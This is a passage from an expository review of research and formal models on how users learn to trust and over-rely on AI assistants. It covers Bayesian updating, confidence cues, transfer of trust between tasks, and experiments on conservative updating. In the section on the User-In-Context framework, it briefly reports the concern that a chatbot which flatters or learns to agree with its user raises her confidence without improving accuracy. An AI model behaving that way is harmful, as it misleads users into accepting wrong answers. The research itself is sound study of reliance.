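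The AI was right half of the time in every condition. The researchers varied only its confidence:

| Condition | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

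In the standard condition, participants accepted wrong answers (judged them to be right) 48% of the time in the first ten trials and 18% of the time in the last ten. Their acceptance of right answers rose from 72% to 90%. Acceptance of wrong answers also fell from 62% to 19% with the overconfident AI and from 68% to 35% with reversed confidence.

The participants learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a model with a single accuracy belief can't produce this pattern. In such a model, a user who started at Beta(7, 3) and saw 25 right and 25 wrong answers would end with a belief of 0.53, and her predicted acceptance of right and wrong answers would fall together.

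The researchers' own model gives each user two numbers. Baseline trust b is her general tendency to believe the AI, and confidence sensitivity w is how much its stated confidence c affects her. On trial t, her estimate v that the answer is right is

$$\log\frac{v_t}{1-v_t} = b_t + w_t \log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

If b is 0 and w is 1, she takes the AI's confidence at face value. If w is 0, she ignores it, and if w is negative, she treats high confidence as a sign of error. After learning whether the AI was right (g = 1) or wrong (g = 0), she adjusts both numbers in proportion to her surprise, g − v:

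$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \alpha_b\,(g_t - v_t)$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_w\,(g_t - v_t)\log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

These are Rescorla-Wagner updates, with separate learning rates α after right and wrong answers.

On average, participants started with b near 0.60 and w near 0.69. A person with these values who sees an answer given with 90% confidence will estimate an 89% chance that it is right. If it turns out to be wrong and she learns at the average rates for the overconfident condition, 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, her b falls to 0.19 and her w to 0.59. Her estimate for the next answer given with 90% confidence is then 82%. For an answer given with 50% confidence, her estimate falls from 65% to 55%.

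The model matched 75% of participants' judgements, compared with 50% for guessing. But the researchers had fitted it to these same judgements, so it may predict a new user's behaviour less accurately.

Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that condition, 44% of participants were non-learners, who judged no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. The non-learners' average w fell to about zero by the end, so they had stopped treating high confidence as a sign that an answer was right but had not learned that it was a sign the answer was wrong. The model then predicts that they would accept right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, as it would for a user with only one accuracy belief. Learners ended with an average w of −2.15.

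The experiment shows that people can learn to reject wrong answers, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The AI was wrong half the time, so a typical participant saw 25 errors in nine minutes. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, Ana would need about 500 questions to see as many. Participants also received feedback after every answer, and the AI's confidence was so informative that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. The participants had no useful judgement of their own about the dots, so the experiment doesn't show how people weigh an AI's confidence against their own.

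### When users stop checking, they stop learning

If Ana learns whether answers are right only by checking them, her decision rule determines what evidence she gets. Once her belief passes 0.917 in the visa example, she stops checking and has no new outcomes to count, so her belief stays the same even if a later update to the assistant makes it much worse.

This can make the effect of an early run of luck permanent. A user who starts at Beta(0.7, 0.3) has a belief of 0.70, but it carries the weight of only one past observation. Three right answers in a row raise it to 0.925, and she stops checking. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, 51% of such users stop checking after their first three questions. They then accept every error, although they would still benefit from checking. Ana, who starts at Beta(7, 3), would need 27 right answers in a row to stop checking, so she is much more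 likely to discover that the assistant is only 80% accurate.

Users who are too pessimistic about an assistant keep checking its answers, which corrects their belief, but users who are too optimistic don't check and so don't get this correction. Lee and See describe how trust can keep growing despite occasional faults because people monitor highly trusted automation less. They also describe how people who distrust a machine don't use it, and so never find out that it is good. This is less likely with an assistant if the user still reads and checks its answers.

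In Biswas's simulation, users also learn the truth only by checking, while unchecked use gives them weaker and overly favourable evidence. When simulated users saw others accept answers without checking, they checked less, and overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. These figures come from assumed behaviour, not data about people, but they suggest that a forecast of one employee's reliance may need to account for what her colleagues do.

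Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, study a way to keep learning without checking everything. They define trust as checking less often when checks are costly. In one of their strategies, a user checks every time until the system has behaved safely for three rounds in a row, and then checks only a quarter of the time. If she finds unsafe behaviour, she goes back to checking every time. Over ten rounds with a safe system, she makes an average of 4.75 checks instead of 10.

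The model also includes developers, who choose between building a safe system at extra cost and building an unsafe one that may bring a penalty. Each user gains 4 units per round from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. A user who checks every round stops using an unsafe system after the first round, so over ten rounds she loses an average of 0.08 per round, plus the cost of checking. If a check costs 0.1, her total loss is 0.18 per round, which is better than the 0.8 she would lose by never checking, but if a check costs 1, her loss rises to 1.08.

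Users and developers then copy whichever strategies have higher payoffs. In simulations where the penalty for unsafe systems was smaller than the cost of making them safe, low-cost checks led developers to build safe systems. When a check cost 1, users stopped checking, developers switched to unsafe systems, and users eventually abandoned them. Across all settings, the model has three stable long-run outcomes: users avoid unsafe systems, widely use unsafe systems, or widely use safe ones. The safe outcome is stable when the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

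A Beta-binomial model treats the assistant's accuracy as a fixed quantity that users learn. In Bashir and colleagues' model, the quality of the system depends partly on whether users check it, so a belief that was accurate while people checked carefully may become too optimistic once they check less. The model doesn't predict whether someone will accept a particular wrong answer, because it treats each system as either safe or unsafe throughout, and the researchers did not test it on people. But its definition of trust is practical for forecasting, because a developer can often observe whether a user opens a cited source or tests the code without asking her how much she trusts the assistant.

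## An assistant with many uses

The models so far mostly give the user a single belief about how accurate the assistant is. This suits the detector in Guo and Yang's drone study, which did only one task, so each time participants learned whether an alarm was correct, they got direct evidence about the next one. Suppose Ana, by contrast, asks her assistant to edit a cover letter, plan a train journey and tell her whether she can take two medicines together. After twenty good edits, she can conclude that it edits well, but how much she can infer about its answers on medicines depends on how closely the two abilities are correlated.

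Users seem to distinguish between tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used the same general-purpose agent for five tasks. Their average trust was 3.10 when it drafted emails, compared with 3.85 to 3.95 for three advisory or low-stakes tasks. Some of this difference may reflect the stakes rather than beliefs about accuracy, because students most wanted to approve the agent's actions when it drafted emails.

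### A two-level model

A two-level model gives the assistant a separate accuracy on each kind of task, but lets these accuracies share a common part. Its accuracy on kind k is

$$\theta_k = \mu + c + s_k$$

Here μ is the accuracy the user expects on any kind of task before trying it. The common part c is how much better or worse than that the assistant is at everything, and s_k is its particular strength or weakness on kind k. The user has to learn both from experience. The sharing factor ρ is the proportion of her initial uncertainty that comes from the common part:

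$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

If experience with one kind of task has brought her belief to m₁, her expectation for a kind she has never tried should be

$$m_2 = \mu + \rho\,(m_1 - \mu)$$

The formula is exact if c and s_k follow normal distributions, and otherwise an approximation.

Suppose Ana's overall expectation is 0.70, and 20 good edits raise her belief about editing to 0.90. With a sharing factor of 0.3, she should expect an accuracy of 0.76 (0.70 + 0.3 × 0.20) on her first question about medicines. Some carryover is rational because the good edits are evidence that this assistant is better than she had assumed. Biswas and colleagues measured a carryover of about this size between tasks in their delegation experiment. A sharing factor of 1 gives 0.90, as if she kept one count for everything, and a factor of 0 gives 0.70, as if she started again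 for each kind of task.

The two-level model also predicts that someone who has used an assistant for many kinds of task will be quicker to rely on it for something new than someone who has used it only for editing, however often. Even if Ana became certain that the assistant never makes a mistake in editing, her expectation for medicines would reach only 0.79. If instead she learned that it was right 90% of the time on five different kinds of task, her expectation for a sixth would be 0.84.

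In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) fitted a similar model to people's expectations. Their 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of an AI or another person. Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate on each topic as the people they were compared with.

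A model with four separate but correlated abilities predicted participants' estimates of AI scores slightly better than a model with one ability. On sets not used for fitting, the four-ability model typically gave the participant's actual estimate a probability of about 18%, compared with 16% for the one-ability model and 8% for guessing.

Participants also expected an AI's abilities to be much more strongly correlated than another person's, although the true correlations were nearly the same. When they learned that a weak AI performed worse than they had expected, they lowered their estimates for all four topics by similar amounts, even though their first estimates for maths and video games had been too low. After 16 rounds of feedback, their estimates were still too close to the AI's overall average. In the two-level model, a sharing factor that is too high produces this error, which makes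 people expect too much of an assistant on its weakest topics.

### Trust transfer between robot tasks

A single sharing factor treats all pairs of tasks alike, but editing a letter is more like writing one than like checking a prescription. Soh, Xie and colleagues, in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, studied how trust spreads between tasks that differ in similarity. Their 32 participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted a machine to do each of three tasks, watched it succeed twice or fail twice at other tasks, and then rated the three again. They did this for a household robot that fetched objects and moved around a flat, and for a simulated self-driving car that parked and drove through junctions.

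Trust spread mostly to similar tasks. With the household robot, participants' trust in the task they had watched differed by an average of 0.28 points from their trust in an unseen task of the same category, and by 1.78 points from their trust in a task of the other category. Trust in the other category also changed, but by less. After a success, trust spread more from hard tasks to easy ones than from easy to hard. In the driving simulator, the difference in trust between the two tasks was 1.25 points when the unseen task was easier and 2.43 when it was harder. After a failure, loss of trust seemed to spread more from easy tasks to hard ones, but the evidence was weaker.

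The researchers then built three models of trust transfer. The first uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The function here gives a person's trust in the robot for every possible task. The model places tasks on a map, using word descriptions such as "pick and place a glass cup", and two tasks share more evidence the closer they are:

$$k(x, x') = e^{-d(x,\,x')^2}$$

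Here d is the distance between tasks x and x′ on the map, which the model learns from the data. After each success or failure, the model updates the whole function by Bayes' rule. It therefore works like a two-level model with a different sharing factor for each pair of tasks.

The distance between two tasks is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why success on a hard task raises trust in easy tasks more than the reverse. Soh and colleagues addressed this by adding imagined past successes and failures, which let the model start with less trust in tasks that seem difficult. Their neural network learns from the data how trust changes, without assuming Bayes' rule. Their combined model starts from the Bayesian update and adds a learned correction.

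The table shows each model's average error on a scale from 0 to 1, first for people and then for tasks left out of the training data.

| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined model | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| Gaussian process with imagined outcomes | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Neural network | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
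| Gaussian process without them | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| One trust level for all tasks | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Constant trust | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |

Distinguishing between tasks improved predictions, especially for tasks the model had not seen. But for new people in the driving simulator, the plain Gaussian process did no better than a model with a single trust level, so task similarity helped little there unless the model also accounted for difficulty. Even the best model was off by about one point on the seven-point scale.

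The combined model's correction was sometimes large when the Bayesian update was close to zero, which suggests that people were not updating purely by Bayes' rule. But removing the Bayesian part made the predictions worse, possibly because the neural network had too little data to predict well on its own.

A forecaster could apply the same method to an assistant by placing users' questions on a map, but the map has to reflect what makes questions similar to users. The word descriptions sometimes failed to do this. One fitted model predicted a trust of 0.83 in the household robot's ability to "navigate to the moon". Participants also saw only two demonstrations per machine and gave ratings instead of deciding whether to rely on the machine.

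### From one answer to another question

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied the same kind of generalization with language models. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models and ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

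For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a model during the survey to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and collected 18,972 responses. They used nearly all of these to train several models to predict whether an answer to one question would change people's beliefs about another, and tested the models on 492 further pairs.

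Each model was scored on the chance that it ranked a pair of questions that changed people's beliefs above a pair that didn't. Guessing scores 0.50. BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored 0.81 after training on the survey data, and Llama-2 13B scored 0.79. A simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right and whether both questions came from the same task scored 0.69. GPT-4 scored 0.64, but it had seen only ten examples. Developers have long since replaced all these models, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well a current model would do. The more lasting result is that people's generalizations are regular enough for a model to predict them from the text of the questions.

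Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. BERT's average predicted probability of a change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colours was unlikely to change how well people expected the model to do on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. This asymmetry is consistent with Bayes' rule if people expect any competent model to get the easy question right.

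Vafa and colleagues also compared how well eight language models matched people's expectations. They had the models answer pairs of questions, and used BERT to estimate what people would believe about the second answer after seeing the first. GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be right, but worst for a user who requires 99%. The researchers concluded that more capable models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

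The evidence for this conclusion is thin. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means people would have given those answers about a 62% chance of being right, compared with about 61% for Alpaca, a much weaker model. With 500 sampled pairs of questions, a difference this small could be due to chance. The scores show more clearly that people would have expected all eight models to get most of these questions right.

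Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people generalize about an AI's performance by assuming that it has one underlying ability and that the same tasks are hard for it as for humans. In August 2023, ChatGPT got 82% of 414 school maths problems right, and its accuracy did not depend on how hard the problems were for people. Participants expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest, so they overestimated its accuracy on the easiest problems. They also lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and raised them more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one.

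It is unclear whether errors on easy tasks reduce reliance more than errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. But the difference between people who had seen errors on simple diagrams, who bid $0.23, and those who had seen errors on complex ones, who bid $0.25, was not significant (p = 0.16).

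The researchers suggest that reliance depends on how clearly people can see where a tool fails, as well as on whether its failures match their expectations. The pattern of failures was easy to spot in their experiment because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty. In ordinary use, someone who sees one odd error may not know what else the assistant gets wrong.

### How uneven ability leads to overreliance

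Suppose Ana asks an assistant for 80 edits and asks it 20 questions about medicines. It gets 95% of the edits and 60% of the questions right, so it makes 4 errors on the edits and 8 on the questions. Overall, it is right 88% of the time. If Ana keeps a single count of right and wrong answers across both tasks, sees every outcome, and accepts any answer she thinks is at least 80% likely to be right, she will come to accept every answer, including all 12 wrong ones.

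If she instead learns the assistant's accuracy on each kind of task separately, she will accept the edits and check the medical answers. She then accepts 86% of the right answers without checking (76 of 88) but only 33% of the wrong ones (4 of 12). Separate beliefs can produce this difference because wrong answers are more common in some kinds of task than in others.

People can fail to learn this even when they see many outcomes. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants chose 60 times whether to give a maths problem to an AI or a human, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems. Humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for both kinds. When the researchers removed the AI's name and other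 humanlike features, only 15% did. This suggests that people assume a single ability partly because they treat the AI like a person.

The assumption works better for people than for language models. Someone who can define a metaphor can usually recognize one, but *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites evidence that language models often pass one test of a concept and fail another that would be easy for a person who understood it. Vafa and colleagues found that Llama-2 70B could keep track of football players swapping positions in one question but failed an almost identical one. Such failures are also a problem for the two-level model, which assumes that accuracy is the same for all questions of one kind. A forecaster could define narrower kinds of question, but the user would then have less experience with each.

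Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains why average accuracy can mislead users even when it is measured correctly. In his model, the AI is reliable near things it knows and unreliable in the gaps between them. He compares the AI to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where the long spans are dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker at a random point on the bridge is on a long span 80% of the time, so the average span they experience is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports halves every span, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones.

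By this reasoning, a better assistant makes fewer errors, but they remain concentrated in particular areas. As its overall record improves, a user who generalizes from that record has less reason to look for those areas. Gans also shows that users are slow to learn where an AI is reliable when questions differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar questions. His model is theoretical and assumes that an assistant's gaps are scattered at random, which may not be true of real assistants.

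### The User-In-Context objection

Models with separate accuracies still describe the user's response only by whether answers are right. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue in *The User-In-Context Framework* that research on trust in automation captures "only part of the variance" in how people respond to chatbots. That research began with systems that did limited tasks, but people also use chatbots for companionship. A chatbot with memory also adapts to its user, so after 500 conversations users are responding partly to behavior they helped shape.

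Their framework puts the user and the chatbot at the centre and adds layers of context, including the immediate purpose of the conversation, the user's work and home life, the company's decisions, the surrounding culture and the length of the relationship. If a chatbot gently disagrees with two users' plans, an experienced user who treats it as a research tool may trust it more afterwards, while a lonely user who has recently started talking to it as a companion may feel rejected and trust it less. A model that counts only right and wrong answers would predict the same response from both if they had seen the same record.

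The objection is also relevant to wrong answers. Fabes and colleagues warn that a chatbot that flatters its user can make her more confident without making her more accurate. If Ana takes agreement as a sign that an answer is right, she will count some errors as successes, and an assistant that learns to agree with her will give her more of these errors.

The best reply is that a forecast of reliance only has to predict whether Ana will accept a particular answer, not explain everything about how people respond to chatbots. The model can represent much of the context with quantities it already has. Alarming news stories could lower her starting belief about the assistant's accuracy, and the forgetting factor that accounts for developer updates could also account for an assistant that adapts to her. If she accepts an answer because disagreeing with a companion feels unkind, the decision rule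 needs an extra term, but her belief about accuracy can stay the same.

The limits that Fabes and colleagues acknowledge in their framework support this reply. They describe it as a guide to where differences between users might come from, and it does not estimate how much each layer matters. They also say that explaining how users and chatbots change each other will probably require formal dynamic models. A researcher could test the objection by adding measures of context to a Bayesian model, such as whether someone uses the assistant as a tool or a companion. The researcher would then check whether the model better predicts acceptance of wrong answers among people whose data were not used to fit it.

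## Where people depart from Bayesian updating

The models so far assume that Ana revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, whether she keeps one belief about the assistant or several. Real users may learn more slowly than the rule implies, pay most attention to the latest answer, or give up on an assistant after one embarrassing mistake. These habits don't all affect overreliance in the same direction, so a forecaster needs to know which ones a user has.

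### An experiment with three tasks

The most detailed evidence comes from the delegation experiment by Biswas and colleagues. Its 240 participants worked on three tasks with what they believed was a single AI system. They judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips, and answered questions about pictures. Each participant completed ten trials per task, for 7,200 trials in all. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right on 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the picture trials. They placed the errors at random within each task and varied the task order so that each task came first, second and third equally often.

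On every trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. Unlike Ana, they couldn't miss an error or count it as a success, so missing feedback can't explain any mistakes in their beliefs about the AI.

For each trial, the researchers calculated how far the Beta-binomial model would have moved the participant's belief, using the prior strength implied by that person's replies about imagined outcomes. They then compared this Bayesian change with the change the participant reported:

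$$\Delta b_t = \sigma\,\Delta b_t^{\text{Bayes}} + \text{error}$$

Before fitting the line, they subtracted each participant's average change in that task from both sides, so a steady upward or downward drift doesn't affect the slope σ. A slope of 1 means beliefs move as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. A slope above 1 means overreaction, and a slope between 0 and 1 means conservatism, where beliefs move in the right direction but not far enough.

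The slope was 0.52 when the researchers used only the replies that passed their strictest check, and between 0.47 and 0.49 under looser rules. The table shows what a slope of 0.5 would mean for Ana, who starts each task at Beta(7, 3).

| Task | AI's accuracy | Ana's belief after ten trials, by Bayes' rule | Ana's belief at half that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Travel | 60% | 65% | 67.5% |
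| Pictures | 90% | 80% | 75% |

Conservatism leaves her too optimistic about the bad assistant and too pessimistic about the good one. If she is 55% sure of her own grammar, she will keep delegating to an AI that is wrong 70% of the time, though a rational updater would have stopped by the end. With the pictures, conservatism reduces overreliance because it makes her less likely to delegate. A forecaster who ignores conservatism will underestimate overreliance on assistants that are worse than users expected, including good assistants that an update has made worse. Kelly and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate an AI's performance relative to their own, which would make slow learning a more common cause of overreliance than of underreliance.

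People learned more slowly than their replies about imagined outcomes implied, but it is less clear that they were breaking Bayes' rule. A stronger prior also slows learning, and the replies may have misstated people's priors. Errors in the replies also lower the regression slope. If someone's replies happen to imply too weak a prior, the model predicts large changes for her, and large predicted changes affect the slope most. Some of the shortfall could come from these errors even if everyone updated perfectly.

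Over ten answers, it matters little for forecasting whether a user is conservative or stubborn but rational, because both update slowly. Over hundreds of answers, a forecaster could tell both of them apart from a user who ignores most feedback, because that user's belief would still be close to where it began.

### Carryover between tasks

A participant whose belief at the end of one task was 10 points higher started the next task about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because they assume a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task.

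That benchmark is too strict. Under the two-level model, a user should start over only if she thinks the assistant's abilities on different tasks are unrelated. The participants knew one system was doing all three tasks, but not that researchers had fixed its accuracy on each, so some carryover was reasonable, and 3 points in 10 isn't obviously too much.

It is also uncertain how much of the 3 points is carryover. Someone who is generally optimistic about AI will report high beliefs at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if the first has no influence on the second. People who trusted automation more did start with higher beliefs, by about 8 points for each extra point on a five-point measure of general trust. Comparing each participant only with themselves reduced the estimate to 0.4 points in 10, which was no longer significant.

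This stricter check probably errs the other way. The opening belief for the second task is the result of the first move between tasks, but it also raises the belief at the end of the second task, which the researchers use to predict the opening belief for the third. With only two moves per participant, this overlap biases the estimate downwards.

The random order of tasks allows a better test. For every 10 points higher the AI's actual accuracy was in the previous task, participants started the next one 0.9 points higher. Someone who had just done the picture questions, where the AI was right 90% of the time, would start about 5 points higher than someone who had just done grammar, where it was right 30% of the time. General optimism can't explain this difference, but something else about the picture task could, because the AI was always most accurate on that task.

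A conservative user with reasonable carryover would show a difference of roughly five points. In the table above, Ana's belief at half speed ends at 75% for pictures and 60% for grammar. If she carries over three tenths of that 15-point difference, she will start the next task 4.5 points higher after pictures than after grammar.

Carryover of trust between tasks increases overreliance when a user moves from a task the assistant does well to one it does badly, mostly on the first few questions of the new task. A developer could detect carryover by comparing how much users rely on the assistant for the same task after different earlier tasks, provided that the users didn't choose the order themselves.

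### Belief, self-confidence and delegation

Participants delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. In a logistic model that included both factors, a 10-point rise in belief in the AI's accuracy multiplied the odds of delegating by 1.21, and a 10-point rise in self-confidence multiplied them by 0.86. Biswas and colleagues conclude that belief in the AI's accuracy is the main driver. But the two coefficients, 1.92 and −1.54, have standard errors of over 0.3, so their difference in size could easily be due to chance.

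Both effects are small compared with what the decision rules in earlier sections assume. In the logistic rule, they correspond to a sharpness k between 1.5 and 2, while the earlier simulation used 10. Suppose Ana has a 73% chance of delegating, and her belief then falls by 30 points. Her chance of delegating would drop to 12% with k = 10, but only to 60% with the coefficient from the experiment.

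Even someone who predicts Ana's belief exactly could therefore expect her to abandon a bad assistant much sooner than she will. Averaging across people may make individual responses look more gradual than they are, and so may noise in the reported beliefs. By the same estimate, starting a task 5 points higher because of carryover would raise the odds of delegating by only about 10%.

Among people who reported the same belief about the AI, the odds of delegating were more than three times as high for picture questions as for grammar questions. Belief would have to differ by 65 points to have the same effect. Belief about the AI was therefore far from enough to predict who would delegate. People may have delegated grammar questions less because they felt surer of their own grammar.

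The experiment provides less evidence about wrong answers in particular. In the original paper, participants choose whether to "let the AI answer for you" and see its answer afterwards, while a later paper on the same data describes them as seeing the answer first. If they chose before seeing it, they could not have delegated less when the answer was wrong. Neither paper compares delegation on right and wrong answers, a comparison that would show how well a model of belief predicts overreliance.

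### Reports that did not move

An August 2026 reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues changes how the experiment's main result looks. Besides the 67.3% of reports that did not change, 9% changed by less than five points. Those that changed moved by about 12 points on average, so a typical record is flat, with occasional jumps.

The slope of 0.494 for all trials is an average over these two kinds of report. In trials where the report changed, the slope was 0.949, close to the Bayesian value of 1. Because the researchers selected those trials based on what participants did, they warn against concluding that people either ignore feedback or respond to it almost perfectly.

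Suppose Ana's belief should fall by 6 points after each error under Bayes' rule, but falls by only 3. She doesn't bother to move the slider for such a small change and waits until her report is off by 6 points, so her report stays the same after the first error and drops by 6 points after the second. A researcher who looks only at the trials where her report moves will find a slope of 1, because each move is as large as Bayes' rule prescribes for one error. Over all trials the slope is 0.5, which correctly reflects that her belief changes half as much as it should.

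Participants were more likely to change their reports when the outcome was further from what they expected. They also changed them more often in the first three trials of a task (about 37% of the time) than later (29% to 33%), and slightly more often after an AI error than after an equally surprising success. AI literacy, self-confidence and general trust in automation did not predict who would give the same report throughout a task.

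Some participants never changed their report within any of the three tasks. Their beliefs were off by an average of 0.295 on a scale from 0 to 1 throughout each task, while everyone else's average error fell from 0.305 to 0.211. The outcomes were about equally surprising for both groups, so already being right can't explain why some participants never changed their reports.

Even 0.211 is a large error. Someone who said 60% for every task would have been wrong by 0.30, 0 and 0.30, or 0.20 on average, though participants had no way to know that 60% was the best constant guess. After ten trials with full feedback, the people who did update were no closer to the truth than this constant guess.

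If a user's reports stay flat because her belief is fixed, overreliance depends almost entirely on her starting point. A user who starts out more confident in the assistant than in herself will keep accepting its wrong answers, however many she sees. Predicting that her next belief will equal her last one will be accurate, even after an update makes the assistant worse, because she won't react to the change. If only her reports are fixed, she may already have started checking the assistant's answers.

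### What a flat report could mean

Biswas and colleagues consider several explanations for the reports. The table applies the main ones to Ana, who starts at Beta(7, 3) and sees two wrong answers followed by two right ones. In this example, someone who learns faster from errors closes 15% of the gap between her belief and the outcome after an error, and 5% after a success.

| Explanation | Reports after each answer | Actual belief at the end |
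|---|---|---|
| Rational updater | 64, 58, 62, 64 | 64% |
| Counts every answer as half | 67, 64, 65, 67 | 67% |
| Never changes her mind | 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70% |
| Updates rationally, rounds to the nearest ten | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 64% |
| Updates rationally, reports only changes of ten points or more | 70, 58, 58, 58 | 64% |
| Learns faster from errors | 60, 51, 53, 55 | 55% |

If Ana is 65% sure of her own answer, she will rely on the assistant only if she gives each of its past answers half weight or never updates her trust in it. A user who rounds the trust she reports has stopped relying on the assistant, even though her reports change almost as little as those of a user who never updates. Steady reports are therefore weak evidence of continued overreliance unless the forecaster also observes what the user does.

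Some apparent departures from Bayesian updating could plausibly arise because people round their estimates or report only changes above some threshold. In *Further perceptions of probability* (Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg, 2024), 60 people estimated the share of blue rings in a box while watching 2,000 draws from it, as the share gradually changed. Half had to drag a slider to adjust their estimate, while for the others the slider followed the mouse. People who had to drag it went about 25 draws between adjustments, compared with 6 for the others. The extra effort had no clear overall effect on accuracy. Telling participants that the contents of the box might change shortened the average gap between adjustments from about 24 draws to 8.

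Forsgren and colleagues conclude that people keep an inner estimate and decide separately when to report a new one. In their second experiment, only 5% to 14% of the errors in people's estimates came from updating too rarely. So many of the unchanged reports in the delegation experiment could come from how researchers asked the question.

The effort of moving the slider can't explain everything, though. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed judgements from 240 students who classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each of 120 or 160 ships, the students learned whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The slider started at 50% each time, so they had to move it to repeat any other answer. Depending on the condition, a model without any learning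 still best described between 7% and 47% of the students whose judgements clearly favoured one model. That share was highest where the adviser's accuracy changed only slightly and for a short time, which left less to learn.

### Why ten trials are too few

Biswas and colleagues fitted 13 models to 656 ten-trial records, each covering one person on one task, to see which explanation suits each participant. They scored each model on fit, with a penalty for every adjustable parameter. The model in which belief never changes scored best on 35.5% of records, the largest share. A model with separate learning rates for better-than-expected and worse-than-expected news scored best on 26.1%. Models with a reporting threshold or rounding each scored best on about 5%, and the standard Beta-binomial model on 0.9%.

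The researchers then tested whether this method can identify the right model, a check called model recovery. For each of seven models, they simulated 25 people who followed it, gave them the same ten-trial task, and refitted all the models to the simulated reports. The method often failed to identify the model that had generated the reports.

| Model that produced the reports | How often the method identified it |
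|---|---|
| Belief never changes | 60% |
| Reports only large changes | 48% |
| Separate rates for good and bad news | 40% |
| Report stays close to the previous one | 16% |
| Gives every outcome too little or too much weight | 8% |
| Weighted outcomes with forgetting | 4% |
| Weighted outcomes with rounding | 4% |

When people round their reports, a series of ten can easily look like no learning, and the scoring favours the no-learning model because it has no parameters to fit. The rounding model scored best on few records, but across all of them it predicted that 67.2% of reports would be unchanged, close to the observed 66.7%. The standard Beta-binomial model predicted 4.9%. The comparison is therefore good evidence that people's reports don't follow the standard model, but it can't be used to estimate what proportion of users have stopped learning.

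The simulations also don't show how often a particular label is right. The method recognizes 60% of simulated people who never change, but if it also labels many simulated learners "never changes", most people with that label could be learners.

Unequal learning from good and bad news would affect overreliance if it were real. A user with the rates in Ana's example would come to believe that a 90% accurate assistant is only 75% accurate, so she would accept fewer wrong answers and reject more right ones. To detect unequal learning, a forecaster has to compare the share of the gap she closes after each kind of outcome, not the raw changes.

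The unevenness may not be a lasting trait of the user, since its direction in Li and Steyvers's experiment depended on whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. They interpret this as people prioritizing the most informative surprises.

### Order effects and first impressions

The Beta-binomial model ignores the order of outcomes, but the judgements that Strickland and colleagues reanalysed depended heavily on the most recent outcomes (a recency effect). The model best described at most 9% of clearly classified students in any condition, even the one where the adviser's accuracy stayed at 75%. It had done much better in the button-pressing experiment by Ostwald and colleagues.

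The best model overall combined two fixed-rate learners. It assumes that each person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and reports the slow one unless the two differ by more than a threshold. A difference that large suggests that the adviser has changed, so the person switches to the fast estimate.

In an example using the average values from one condition, the person starts at 78%, with a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 31 points. One error lowers the reported belief only to 76%. After a second error in a row, the slow estimate is 73% and the fast one is 33%, so the person reports 33%. One right answer then brings the two estimates within 31 points of each other, and the reported belief rises to 74%.

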